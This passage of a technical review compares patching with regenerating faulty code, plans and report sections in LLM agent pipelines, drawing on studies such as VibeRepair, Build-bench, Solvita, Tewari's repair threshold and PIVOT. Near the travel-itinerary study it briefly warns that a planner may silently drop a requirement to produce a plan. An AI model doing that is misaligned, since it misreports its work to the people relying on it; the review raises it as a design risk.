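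Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all, that this work is unavoidable because a specification precise enough to produce a reliable program has to resemble code. Her example is the specification for Symphony, an OpenAI project for coordinating coding agents, which contains database fields, formulas and long passages of pseudocode. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs. After she had them fixed, the program still made no progress on a request to create an empty code repository. We can't tell from one attempt in one language how often regeneration fails, but the specification evidently left out something important despite its length.

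A correction to a shared specification can also break programs that already work. Drew Breunig's *All You Need is Specs?* (2026) describes a small library that consists only of a specification and 125 tests. Users ask a coding agent to generate the program in the language they need. If someone adds a line to prevent a bug in the Elixir version, the maintainer has to check whether the Ruby and Python versions still work, and whether that depends on which coding agent is used. The same problem arises when a planner rewrites a shared instruction to correct one section.

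Fowler accepts part of this criticism. In a June 2026 post listed on *Regenerative Software*, he writes that mature programs contain lessons that nobody wrote down, in details such as retries and time limits. Regenerating a program from its specification would lose those lessons unless the tests covered them. A finished section can contain similar details, such as a qualification that an executor added after reading a source.

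### Repairing a specification with VibeRepair

*Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair* (Zhu, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the specification-first approach to repair. Its system, VibeRepair, has a model describe a faulty function's purpose, inputs, outputs and step-by-step behaviour, including the fault. The model then uses the failed tests to work out what the function should do, corrects the description and generates new code from it. If the new code fails a test, the system returns to the description instead of patching the code.

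In one case, a program split command-line arguments such as "--foo=bar" at the equals sign without checking whether "--foo" was a valid option. Repeated attempts to repair the code directly changed only minor details and left this mistake in place. VibeRepair's first corrected description was also wrong, because it allowed the program to treat everything after an unknown option as ordinary text. A failed test exposed this, and the code generated from the next description passed.

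Zhu and colleagues compared VibeRepair with ReinFix, a system that edits code directly, on real Java bugs from the Defects4J collection. Both systems used GPT-4o. The table shows how many bugs each system repaired correctly in the two parts of the collection, which contain 391 and 438 bugs.

| Bugs | VibeRepair, part 1 | ReinFix, part 1 | VibeRepair, part 2 | ReinFix, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
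| All | 174 | 146 | 178 | 145 |
| Spread over several functions | 39 | 22 | 23 | 15 |
| Limited to a single line | 53 | 57 | 55 | 56 |

VibeRepair did better overall and clearly better on bugs that required changes to several functions, while ReinFix was slightly ahead on single-line bugs. This resembles the building-cost calculation, where correcting the plan is worthwhile for a widespread error but unnecessary for a slip in one place. The differences on single-line bugs are too small to support that comparison strongly.

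VibeRepair also tried fewer candidate repairs, at most 15 per bug, against 45 for ReinFix. But some of its advantage came from an extra component that searched the program and a database of earlier repairs when the first attempt failed. Without the extra component, VibeRepair repaired 147 bugs in part 1, only one more than ReinFix, though it still led by 167 to 145 in part 2. ReinFix had access to similar material, so the full versions are probably the fairer comparison.

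Zhu and colleagues took ReinFix's results from earlier work and did not test a version of VibeRepair that edited the code directly with everything else unchanged, so the experiment can't separate the effect of correcting the description from other differences between the systems. Zhu and colleagues also told VibeRepair where each bug was. A working pipeline has to find the fault first, and mistakes in locating it would reduce any advantage of correcting the description.

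The tests also missed some faults, so regenerating from a corrected specification still requires a good verifier. In part 1, 223 of VibeRepair's repairs passed every test, but people who compared them with the developers' own repairs found that 49 were wrong.

### Correcting the plan and the text together

*Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) gives a simple rule for choosing between the two. The team should revise the specification if it was wrong or incomplete, and fix the code if the specification was valid but the code doesn't meet it.

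The rule still doesn't determine how much code to regenerate after the specification changes. CodeSpeak, which generates programs from specifications, turns a change in the specification into a matching change in the code. This is close to correcting the outline and patching every recorded use. Phoenix, another such tool, keeps the dependency record needed for such patching. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it tracks each step from a line of the specification to the generated code, so it can regenerate only the code affected by a change.

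*The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a system that lets people and agents edit the code, then compares the code with the specification and blocks the change if the two disagree. This addresses the problem of undocumented fixes without requiring the code to be regenerated.

A report pipeline could use a similar check to compare the figures in every section with the outline before delivery. A patch to section 3 alone would fail this check until the planner corrected line 14. The check would still miss an error that appears in both the outline and the sections.

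## Patching or regenerating: what the experiments found

Most experiments on this question take one faulty artefact, usually a program, and compare editing it with writing it again from scratch. This is a narrower choice than the one in the eight-section report. Hardly any experiments send an error report to a planner and rerun the stages that depend on its plan. The results therefore apply fairly directly to an executor with a faulty section, or to a planner with one wrong line in its outline, but they are weaker evidence on how much downstream work to redo after the outline changes.

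*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) cites a study in which Luan and colleagues returned failed multi-agent runs to a chosen point and regenerated everything after it. An intervention aimed at the observed symptom repaired 20.2% of 536 failures, while rerunning without guidance repaired 6.9%. Since both methods regenerated the later work, the study supports giving a rerun some direction but doesn't compare regeneration with patching.

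### Where fresh attempts did better

Jha's own experiment began with 488 failed Python programs, written by three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters. To find the likely fault in each program, Jha ran the tests and recorded which lines each test executed. Every line then received a suspicion score:

s = f ÷ √(F × (f + p))

Here, F is the number of failing tests, and f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute the line. Suppose two tests fail and eight pass. If both failing tests and two passing tests execute a line, it scores 2 ÷ √(2 × 4), or 0.71. A line that all ten tests execute scores 0.45, so it is less suspicious.

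The experiment then compared three ways to get a working program, with 16 attempts each. The first cut out the most suspicious lines and had the model fill the gap from the surrounding code. The second, a placebo, did the same with a gap of equal length elsewhere in the program. The third had the model write a new program from scratch (independent resampling).

With the tests a real system would have, this method found a usable fault location for only 44 of the 488 programs, largely because 212 passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones. For the main comparison, Jha used extra tests to locate faults in 177 programs.

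| Result | Suspicious lines replaced | Random lines replaced | Fresh program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 4.3% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| Programs solved within 16 attempts | 6.8% | 1.1% | 27.8% |
| Attempts that returned the same program | 48.9% | 41.4% | 10.2% |

A single fresh attempt solved more than 16 targeted edits did. Each edit took about 22 generated tokens and a fresh attempt about 371, so the 16 edits together used nearly as many tokens as the fresh attempt.

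Many edits failed because the model wrote back exactly the lines that the experiment had removed. The same model had written the surrounding code, which made those lines a very likely completion. But this explains only part of the result. Among attempts that changed the program, 8.5% of edits succeeded, versus 11.3% of fresh attempts. Widening the typical gap from one line to five nearly eliminated exact repeats, but edits still did worse.

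The result varied between models. Gemma 4 did slightly better with edits, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Mistral Small, which Jha added later to check the finding, succeeded in 0.6% of its edits and 11.9% of its fresh attempts. On the 44 programs with faults that the visible tests could locate, edits succeeded 10.7% of the time and fresh attempts 12.4%, a difference too small to show which method is better.

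In this experiment, the prompt for the edits also included very little information. It showed the model where the gap was, but not the failed test or the expected result. In the building-cost example, this would be like blanking out "84 million" in the outline and asking the planner to fill the space without giving it the source figure. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on location alone, but weaker evidence about patching from a full error report.

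Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, gave models the whole faulty program instead. They collected about 3,000 submissions from seven people on Codeforces, a programming competition site, and paired each faulty submission with the same person's later correct one. The models either fixed the faulty program with as few changes as possible or solved the problem from scratch, with one attempt each.

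The researchers grouped the programs by how similar the faulty version was to the human fix. They measured similarity by dividing the number of lines the two versions shared by the total number of shared, deleted and added lines. A 50-line program with one changed line scores 49 ÷ 51, or 96%. The table shows the percentage of 356 test cases that each of two models solved.

| Similarity to the human fix | GPT-5.1, fix | GPT-5.1, from scratch | GPT-5 nano, fix | GPT-5 nano, from scratch |
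|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 83 | 97 | 80 | 87 |
| 70–80% | 91 | 97 | 83 | 89 |
| 80–90% | 86 | 98 | 74 | 92 |
| 90–100% | 95 | 93 | 73 | 90 |

Starting from scratch did better than patching in every group except one, where GPT-5.1 had nearly correct programs to fix. Patching led there by about two programs out of 115. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, had its worst results on the nearly correct programs, perhaps because it couldn't find such small faults.

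The comparison probably favours writing a new program over fixing the faulty one. Codeforces problems have been public for years, so the models may have seen solutions to them in training. When asked to fix a program, the models received the faulty code and a verdict such as "wrong answer", but not the test it failed.

Asking for few changes also seems to have lowered the success rate. When Stoica and colleagues used a longer prompt that put more emphasis on minimal edits, GPT-5.1 preserved more of the original code but solved 77% of the cases in the 80–90% group, down from 86%. If a planner tells an executor to change as little as possible, the executor may make a small change that leaves the fault in place.

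### Rewriting whole files

*Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests repairs on a larger scale with Build-bench, a benchmark of 268 real software packages that build on one of two common processor types, x86 and ARM, but fail on the other. In one mode, the model rewrote each suspect file. In the other, it wrote a patch listing the lines to delete and add, which a tool then applied. After a failed build, the model received the new log and could try again, for up to three rounds.

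When moving packages from x86 to ARM, almost all of the six models did better regenerating whole files than patching them. GPT-5, the strongest model, built 103 of 163 packages with whole files and, judging by its success rates for each type of failure, 95 with patches. From ARM to x86, it built 31 of 105 with whole files and 42 with patches. Across both directions, that makes 134 packages with whole files and 137 with patches.

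GPT-5 was about equally successful with the two methods, although most of the other models did slightly better with whole files, both when moving to ARM and when moving to x86. The type of failure doesn't explain the difference. On compilation errors, GPT-5 did better with whole files when moving to ARM (63% against 49%) and with patches when moving to x86 (33% against 18%). Each model had only one run per package, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

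Patching was much faster than regenerating whole files and used far fewer tokens. In the move to ARM, GPT-5's average time per package fell from 31 minutes to nine, and its average use fell from 1.83 million tokens to 0.76 million. Including the tokens used on failed packages, each successful build took about 2.9 million tokens with whole files and 1.3 million with patches.

Some patches failed because of their formatting rather than the repair itself. The tool needs exact line numbers and markers for added and deleted lines. It corrected simple slips, but a badly malformed patch could still fail to apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest this as one reason patches succeeded less often. They also suggest that writing a whole file helps a model keep the file's parts consistent.

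One package, texmath, failed because the compiler didn't recognise one of its settings. When GPT-5 regenerated whole files, it took three rounds to switch off a group of compiler settings, add two installation steps, and then correct the form of those steps. When it wrote a patch instead, it added a short script that removed the setting, and the package built in the first round. GPT-5 identified the same cause both times, but the patch made fewer unrelated changes. A successful build doesn't prove that either version works as intended.

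### Where patching did better

*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for patches in a system that solves programming competition problems. A planner chooses an approach, and a solver writes the program and repairs it by replacing exact passages of code. The paper compared this with rewriting the whole program after each failure. Both versions could use up to eight iterations and had the same access to earlier examples.

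With GPT-5.4, patching solved 82.4% of the problems in the CodeContests benchmark, and regeneration solved 75.8%. On AetherCode, a harder benchmark, patching solved 49.3% and regeneration 41.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.3% of the APPS problems with patching and 64.3% with regeneration. It averaged 3.2 iterations with patching and 4.5 with regeneration.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to regeneration repeatedly breaking parts that the previous draft had right. But the system accepted a patch only if every test that had passed before still passed. If regenerated programs didn't have to meet the same condition, some of patching's gain may come from this rule, and regeneration would get that part of the gain too if it used the rule.

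The token savings were large but are hard to interpret. The baseline was the number of tokens needed to write eight full programs every time. On CodeContests, GPT-5.4 saved 91.2% with patches and 67.4% with regeneration, so patching used about a quarter as many tokens. But even a run that stopped after one full program of average length would save only 87.5%. Saving more than that is possible only if the first drafts were shorter than the average regenerated program, so length differences must account for part of the saving.

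Patching also sometimes failed in this system when the whole approach was wrong. The solver treated the problem as a local fault and kept making inconsistent edits until it ran out of iterations. A report-writing system that only patches sections could fail in the same way when the outline answers the wrong question.

*Don't Regenerate, Debug* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage for repair. The study used 27 kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an AI chip. The kernels, written for Huawei's Ascend chips, compiled and ran but gave slightly wrong numbers. One kernel added up a list at high precision, while the reference version rounded after every addition. Three lines of code that added the same rounding fixed it.

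A repair agent had one task per kernel, with several rounds of diagnosis and editing allowed. For comparison, an existing system from Huawei generated each kernel from scratch in three separate trials. Repair produced a correct kernel in 18 of the 27 cases, and regeneration in 11. Eleven kernels succeeded only with repair, and four only with regeneration. Including tokens read from a cache, repair used 28 million tokens per success and the three trials together used 398 million.

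Several features of the experiment favoured repair. Huawei's system had already got all 27 kernels wrong, and Sun and colleagues used the same system for the fresh attempts. They had also picked kernels that were nearly right, so much of the code could be kept. Finally, the repair agent had a collection of known fixes for these chips, without which it repaired 13 kernels instead of 18.

Huawei's system also has its own repair mode, which started from the same faulty kernels and fixed 12. That is only one more than the 11 from three fresh trials combined, but well above the average of seven for a single trial. Editing a nearly correct kernel therefore still looks worthwhile, although much of the gap between 18 and 11 seems to come from what the repair agent knew about the chip.

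### Rewriting with feedback

In some studies, "repair" means regenerating the whole program with the failed version and its error message in the prompt, so these studies test feedback rather than patching. In the best-known early example, Olausson and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of repair helped GPT-4 but often failed to help weaker models such as GPT-3.5, and sometimes made their results worse. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest.

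In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) repeated the test with seven newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. All of them improved with up to four rounds of repair, gaining 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval. For four of the models, Arimbur also compared five attempts with feedback against five independent samples.

| Model | Solved with feedback | Solved with fresh samples | Tokens with feedback | Tokens with fresh samples |
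|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

The larger models did at least as well with feedback as with fresh samples. But the two methods used different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The repairs used 0, which makes the output nearly the same each time, and the fresh samples used 0.8. Arimbur acknowledges that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of feedback from that of temperature. The comparison also depends on a few problems, since Llama 3.3 70B's lead is four out of 164.

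The feedback loop used fewer tokens because it stopped as soon as a program passed, rather than because its repairs were better. The other method drew five samples for every problem. Qwen3 solved 144 of the 164 problems on its first try, so the feedback loop needed about 225 calls, compared with 820 for fresh sampling. Each call with feedback was longer, at about 450 tokens instead of 270. Fresh sampling that also stopped at the first success might have used about 60,000 tokens, less than the 102,000 for repair.

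### Editing prose

Changes are easier to miss in a finished text than in a program, which usually comes with tests. In *PatchWrite*, Yang (2026) studied this problem in scientific papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that is compiled into a PDF. PatchWrite lets a model replace up to 40 consecutive lines and keeps the edit only if the document compiles without serious errors, every citation is in the bibliography or already in the paper, and every reported number appears in the experiment log. Otherwise, it restores the previous version.

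In the main test, Yang put each of eight kinds of fault into 24 short articles, making 192 cases. The faults included an invented citation, a wrong number and an unclosed formula. Rewriting the whole block fixed the fault and produced a document that compiled in every case. But it also changed an unrelated sentence, which now said a model had 16 layers instead of 12. PatchWrite's line edits didn't change that sentence in any of the 192 cases.

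The test shows that a successful compile doesn't rule out a wrong number elsewhere in the text. It doesn't measure how often a language model causes such damage, because a script made all the changes and changed 12 to 16 on purpose. The losses that Laban and colleagues measured after repeated edits are better evidence that models cause this kind of damage themselves.

Yang then had a real model, Qwen3.7-Plus, propose the line edits for the same 192 cases. PatchWrite accepted 144 of them. The other 48 all involved a leftover "to do" note or an unknown command, where the model tried to delete the line by replacing it with nothing. PatchWrite rejected these edits because it didn't allow empty replacements. In normal use, a rejected edit leads to a rewrite of the whole section, so this gap in the editing format brings back the risk that the line edits were meant to avoid.

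Telling the model to turn the unwanted note into a comment, which hides it from the PDF, raised the share of edits accepted to 100%. The share of accepted edits that fully fixed the fault fell from 93.8% to 84.9%, because the note was still in the file, but the number of faults fixed rose from 135 to 163 out of 192. Letting the model delete a line would have been more direct.

Some of the accepted edits did harm. In the first run, eight of the 144 dropped the sentence about the 12 layers. The number check also only looks for each number somewhere in the log, so it would pass two correct figures that had been swapped. For the building-cost report, comparing each figure with the named row in the source table would be safer.

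### Starting again from the first error

A middle course between patching and regenerating is to keep the work before the first error and redo the rest. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this to mathematical solutions. One agent turns the solution into an ordered list of claims, and another checks them one at a time, using software for algebra and logic where necessary. Checking stops at the first false or incomplete claim. The system then summarises the evidence, and a correction agent reworks the solution from that point.

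In one example, a solution reaches x² = 4 but continues only with x = 2. Its final answers, 2 and −1, both satisfy the original equation, so substituting them reveals no error. However, the claim that the solution has found every root of x² = 4 is false, because −2 is missing. The correction can start at that step and keep the earlier algebra.

Across five sets of difficult problems and four models, the method averaged 63.8% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for the best of the other methods tested. That gain also comes from the tools and the step-by-step checks, so it doesn't measure how much restarting midway contributed.

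Zou and colleagues also prove that a solution that passes every check is correct and complete if the claims cover everything the problem requires and each check is reliable. The proof works step by step, since each claim follows from the problem and earlier claims. A language model can't guarantee either condition. If the model misses an early error, the restart begins after that error and the new work builds on a false step.

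DS-STAR does something similar when it deletes a faulty step of a plan and everything after it. This method suits work in which each step depends on the one before, but it suits a report less well because section 4 may not depend on section 3.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in where they started and in what they told the model about the fault. The table gives one result from each main comparison.

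| Study | Starting point | Information about the fault | Patch or revision | Rewrite or fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha | Failed programs | Location of the suspicious lines | 6.8% in 16 attempts | 10.1% in one attempt |
| Stoica and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | People's faulty programs, at least 60% similar to the fix | Verdict only | 89% | 96% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 | Packages that build on another processor | Build log | 137 of 268 | 134 of 268 |
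| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | The system's own drafts | Test results and a diagnosis | 82.4% | 75.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | Kernels with slightly wrong results | Measurements and known fixes | 18 of 27 | 11 of 27 in three trials |
| Arimbur, Llama 3.3 70B | Failed functions | Error message | 93.3%, rewriting with feedback | 90.9% |

The results depend on how close the first attempt was to correct. Repair did best on the kernels, which were designed to be nearly right, and it went wrong in Solvita when the whole approach was mistaken. GPT-5.1 did better with repair than with regeneration only on programs that needed very few changes. A section with one wrong figure is very close to correct, but one that misunderstands its question may have little worth keeping.

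The quality of the information about the fault seems at least as important. The two studies that clearly favoured fresh attempts gave the model only the fault's location or only a verdict, while those that favoured patching gave it test results, measurements or known fixes. In Arimbur's experiment, models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, which the error message identifies, but only about 45% of errors where the program simply gave a wrong result.

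An exact location still helps when it comes with other information. Jha cites an experiment by Al Awad and Ivanov on faults in large collections of code. Naming the file that contained the fault raised the share of problems solved from 44.7% to 52.4%. When a model had to predict the file, the share rose only to about 49%.

A patch also has to be able to change every part that contains the fault. Jha's edits could change only one short passage, so they could not fix a mistake spread over several places. Solvita's solver could change any part of the program, and in Build-bench the model could patch any file.

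Counting tokens instead of attempts can also change which method looks better. In Jha's experiment, an edit succeeded less than half as often as a fresh attempt but used one-seventeenth as many tokens, so edits look about seven times as efficient per token. If attempts were independent, 16 edits with a 4.3% chance each would solve about half of the programs. They solved only 6.8%, because the successes came repeatedly from the same few programs. The useful measure is therefore how many different faults a method repairs for a given number of tokens.

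The token counts are usually incomplete as well. Jha counted only the tokens that the model generated, although the prompt for each edit contained the rest of the program. Both a patch and a new version also need to be checked, which uses more tokens if a language model does the checking.

As a rough rule, trying one patch before a fresh attempt saves tokens on average if the patch's chance of success is greater than (c + v) ÷ (C + v), where the patch uses c tokens, the fresh attempt C, and each check v. This assumes that a failed patch does no harm and is left out of the prompt for the fresh attempt.

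For Jha's edits, with tests that use no tokens, the threshold success rate is 22 ÷ 371, or about 6%, and the edits fell below it at 4.3%. With the earlier figures of 40 tokens for a patch and 1,000 for a new section, the threshold is 4% if an ordinary program does the checking and 36% if a model does it using 500 tokens per check. Replacing "84 million" with the figure from the source document would easily meet either threshold. A patch made in response to a vague complaint about a section might not, in which case it is better to regenerate the section first.

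## Repairing part of a plan or replacing it

A planner that receives an error report can change one step, rebuild the part of the plan that depends on that step, or start again. VeriMAP replaces the whole plan, while DS-STAR keeps the steps before the faulty one. The choice matters mainly because it determines how much downstream work the system must redo. In the earlier token calculation, revising the outline took 500 tokens, and each section that had to follow the new outline took another 1,000.

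### What classical planning found

Researchers studied whether to repair or replace a plan long before language models existed. Their planners were search programs that received a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions, and looked for a sequence of actions that reached the goal.

In 1995, Nebel and Koehler proved that reusing an old plan is no easier in the worst case than planning from scratch. According to Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, they also proved that changing a plan conservatively, by keeping as much of it as possible, can be strictly harder. A conservative planner has to find a valid plan and also work out which old steps can stay.

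A worst-case proof is a poor guide to typical problems, where repair often does well. In 2006, Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina compared repair with replanning experimentally and introduced plan stability, a measure of how far a new plan is from the old one. On one set of delivery problems, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, compared with 66.0% for replanning. Replanning sometimes kept as little as 15–20% of the original plan. The advantage of repair grew with the size of the problem.

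Fox and colleagues argued that plan stability is valuable because observers and cooperating agents rely on the plan. The executors in a report pipeline also rely on it, since each has written a section to match its part of the outline.

Later work developed ways to limit a repair to part of a plan. Many planners store a plan as a tree, in which each task branches into smaller tasks and finally into actions. *Implicit Dependency Detection for HTN Plan Repair*, by Zaidins, Roberts and Nau, describes two earlier programs that repair such a tree when an action fails. IPyHOP replans everything after the failure, while SHOPFIXER uses a dependency graph to replace only parts of the tree. Unlike these two programs, the paper's own program, IPyHOPPER, simulates the rest of the plan to predict later failures.

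### A threshold for repairing, replanning or giving up

None of this work gave a general rule for choosing between repair and replanning. Tewari proposed one in November 2026. The planner compares the value of three responses and chooses the highest:

Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ × n × δ_R(d)

Replan: V − c_P − σ × n × δ_P

Abandon: W

The table defines the symbols and gives Tewari's baseline values, which are illustrative and don't come from a real system.

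| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Actions left in the plan | 30 |
| d | Depth of the damage, or the share of those actions that the fault affects directly or through dependencies | 0 to 1 |
| V | Value of completing the best plan now available | 40 |
| c_R(d) and c_P | Cost of working out a repair and a new plan | 6d^1.2 and 3 |
| Δ(d) | How much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one | 8d^1.5 |
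| δ_R(d) and δ_P | Changes to the plan, per action, from a repair and a new plan | 0.25d and 0.8 |
| σ | Stability price, or the cost to others of each change | Varies |
| W | Value of giving up, for example by handing the problem to a person | 30 |

Suppose a fault affects half the plan, so d is 0.5. Working out the repair adds a loss of 2.6, and the repaired plan is worth 2.8 less than the best one, for a total loss of 5.4. Making a new plan adds a loss of only 3, so replanning is better if nobody else depends on the plan.

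Now suppose each change imposes a loss of 0.25 on other people or agents. The repair makes 3.75 changes on average, which raises its total loss to about 6.4, while the new plan makes 24, which raises its total loss to 9. Repair now has the lower total loss, even though it produces a worse plan.

The losses from repair grow with the depth of the damage, while those from replanning stay the same, so the better choice switches from repair to replanning at most once as the damage deepens. With the baseline values, it switches when the fault affects about 32% of the plan if σ is 0, and about 65% if σ is 0.25.

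If σ is high enough, repair beats replanning at every depth. Tewari calls this stability lock-in. The boundary is the value of σ at which the two are equal even when the fault affects the whole plan:

σ = [c_R(1) + Δ(1) − c_P] ÷ [n × (δ_P − δ_R(1))] = (6 + 8 − 3) ÷ (30 × 0.55), or about 0.67

Giving up and handing the problem over is best when it is worth more than either repairing or replacing the plan. If σ is 0.5, a new plan is worth 40 − 3 − 12 = 25, less than the 30 from handing the problem over. The planner should then repair damage that affects up to about 64% of the plan and hand the problem over if the damage is more extensive.

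The stability penalty, σ, matters more as planning takes less compute. If a new plan takes almost no compute and σ is 0, replanning is the better choice under the formulas after nearly every disturbance. Language models can write a new outline in very few tokens, so a pipeline that counts only the planner's tokens will replan too often. A builder can estimate part of σ from the tokens needed to rerun and recheck the executors' work.

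The number of actions a failure affects depends on how the plan's actions depend on one another. If one randomly chosen action fails in a plan of n actions, the expected number of affected actions is 1 + R ÷ n, where R counts the pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or indirectly. In a report with eight sections, each building on the one before, a fault in one section affects 4.5 sections on average, including itself, compared with only one if the sections are independent.

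Depth measures how much work a fault affects, which can differ greatly from how much has to change. The wrong building cost affects the outline entry and five of the eight sections, but the planner needs to correct only one number. Those six artefacts are 67% of the nine, well past the 32% at which the baseline favours a new plan when σ is 0. The cost curves for this kind of error would have to be much flatter than the baseline. Tewari suggests estimating the quality gap Δ by occasionally running both repair and replanning on the same fault.

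The theory can also be used to calculate the value of diagnosing how deep the damage is. Suppose σ is 0 and the fault is equally likely to affect 12% or 52% of the plan. Without a diagnosis, replanning is slightly better on average. If the planner knew that only 12% was affected, it could repair the plan instead and save about 2.2. This would happen half the time, so a diagnosis is worth up to 1.1. If every likely depth falls on the same side of the threshold, a diagnosis has no value because it can't change the decision.

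In a longer version of the model, faults keep occurring and each repair adds "patch debt", which makes the plan harder to use. The planner should leave very small mismatches alone, repair larger ones, and rebuild the plan once the debt outweighs the benefit of repairing it. This rule assumes that repairs make a plan messier. A repair that also simplifies the plan would reduce the debt.

Tewari tested the repair threshold on nearly 4,000 random settings of the model and found no violations. This is good evidence that the results follow from the assumptions, but the test involved no agents, so it can't show whether real repair costs behave this way.

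### Comparing the options on travel itineraries

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, made the most direct comparison of repair and replanning. They started with complete travel itineraries and made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. Each method received the original request, the old itinerary, the disruption and the updated travel data, and had to return an itinerary that still met the whole request.

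For full replanning, a language model extracted the requirements, and a constraint solver, a program that searches for a combination satisfying a set of rules, built a new itinerary without trying to keep the old one. For hierarchical repair, IPyHOPPER, which used no language model, replaced the part of the plan tree around the failure and moved up a level if that didn't work. For local editing, a language model added, replaced or deleted items in the old itinerary, with two rounds for one disruption and one more for each additional disruption.

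The study had 500 cases with one disruption and 200 with two or three at once. The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. The figures for edits and for the share of the itinerary kept are averages over successful revisions.

| Measure | Full replanning | Hierarchical repair | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disruption: success | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| One disruption: edits | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
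| One disruption: itinerary kept | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| One disruption: tokens per case | 1,369 | 0 | 23,469 |
| Several disruptions: success | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Several disruptions: edits | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Several disruptions: itinerary kept | 57% | 87% | 86% |
| Several disruptions: tokens per case | 1,594 | 0 | 67,631 |

With one disruption, replanning and hierarchical repair differed by one success in 500 cases, but replanning made more than six times as many changes. With several disruptions, replanning succeeded in eight more of the 200 cases than hierarchical repair. That lead depended on the model, because replanning with DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash succeeded in 85.5% and 84.0% of cases, below the 89.0% for hierarchical repair.

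Local editing had the most trouble when a flight, a hotel and an attraction all became unavailable. With Gemini, it solved 19 of those 50 cases, compared with 41 for hierarchical repair and 46 for replanning. The groups used different itineraries, though, so the number of disruptions may not be the only reason.

The results also suggest combining the two best methods. In the 200 cases with several disruptions, hierarchical repair succeeded in 178, replanning in 186, and both in 167, so at least one succeeded in 197. A system that tried hierarchical repair first and replanned only after a failure could have solved 98.5% of these cases, and most travellers would have kept most of their itinerary. It would need a verifier that recognises every failed repair, and a short time limit on repair, because 12 of IPyHOPPER's 22 failures ran for the full 300 seconds.

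In 125 of the cases with one disruption, the request required a hotel that was no longer available, so the correct response was to report that no valid itinerary existed. DeepSeek detected all 125 conflicts with local editing but only 85 with replanning. A planner needs to be allowed to report that no valid plan exists, or it may produce a plan by silently dropping a requirement.

Tewari points out that the study fits the threshold theory, since replanning beat hierarchical repair only with several disruptions and the strongest model. But the theory's cost curves were not fitted to the data, so the support is weak. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the methods differed in feedback, search limits and available options, as well as in how much of the plan they changed.

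The token counts are unlikely to carry over to report writing. Replanning used few tokens because a solver built the itinerary after one short model call, and no such solver exists for an outline. The methods also had an exact list of the failed bookings, while a planner often has to find the fault first.

### Keeping the steps before the fault

*PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, like DS-STAR, keeps the steps before a fault. The agent writes a plan, compares it with the results of its tool calls, and looks for the earliest step that those results contradict. It then rewrites the plan from that step onwards. A final check compares the assembled result with every requirement in the original request.

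Zhang and colleagues removed one stage at a time on 120 travel-planning tasks. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over five models. The plain agent alternates between reasoning and using tools.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 53.1 |
| Full PIVOT | 63.8 |
| Without the initial plan | 52.4 |
| Without the search for the faulty step | 59.6 |
| Without the rewriting stage | 53.0 |
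| Without the final check | 50.5 |

Removing the plan, the rewriting or the final check eliminated the entire gain. With Claude Opus 4.6, PIVOT without the final check scored 76.4, nearly ten points below the plain agent. The other stages therefore seem to lower the score unless the result is checked as a whole. One reason could be that each repaired step is sound but the total exceeds the budget, a problem that Zhang and colleagues observed with local repair.

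They also tested repair scope more directly. With the same diagnosis, continuing from the work already done scored 5.6 points higher than replanning from the original request. Broad replanning often fixed one problem but caused others. In one kind of failure, an agent replaced a poorly chosen flight but lost planned attractions, meal times or workable transfers.

It can be hard to tell where to restart. In 27 of 112 failed runs, the agent got the correct value from a tool but wrote a different one when it put the final plan together. Correcting that last step should be enough to fix those errors.

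Other runs had gone wrong much earlier. Zhang and colleagues had a model continue failed runs from different points to find the last point from which it could still succeed. Of the 20 runs for which this gave an answer, 14 became unrecoverable in the middle, four at the first step and two at the last. A single attempt at this test came within one step of the majority result 63% of the time. So if a restart fails, it makes sense to try once from an earlier step before discarding the whole plan.

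The quality of the report mattered even more on shopping tasks. PIVOT solved 55.8% of them when Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own work, and 98.3% when the model received a list of missed requirements from the benchmark's evaluator, without instructions for meeting them. As with RefineBench, a working system would rarely have such exact feedback.

### Widening the repair in stages

Robot systems often try a local recovery first and replan more widely if it fails. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) describes a robot that looks for a short series of actions, called a bridge, leading from its unexpected situation back to a later step of the old plan. If it finds no bridge, it searches for a new plan to the goal. It needed this fallback only 14 times in 152 successful trials, mostly when few steps of the old plan remained. Local recovery was faster than replanning from scratch in all but one group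 of tasks.

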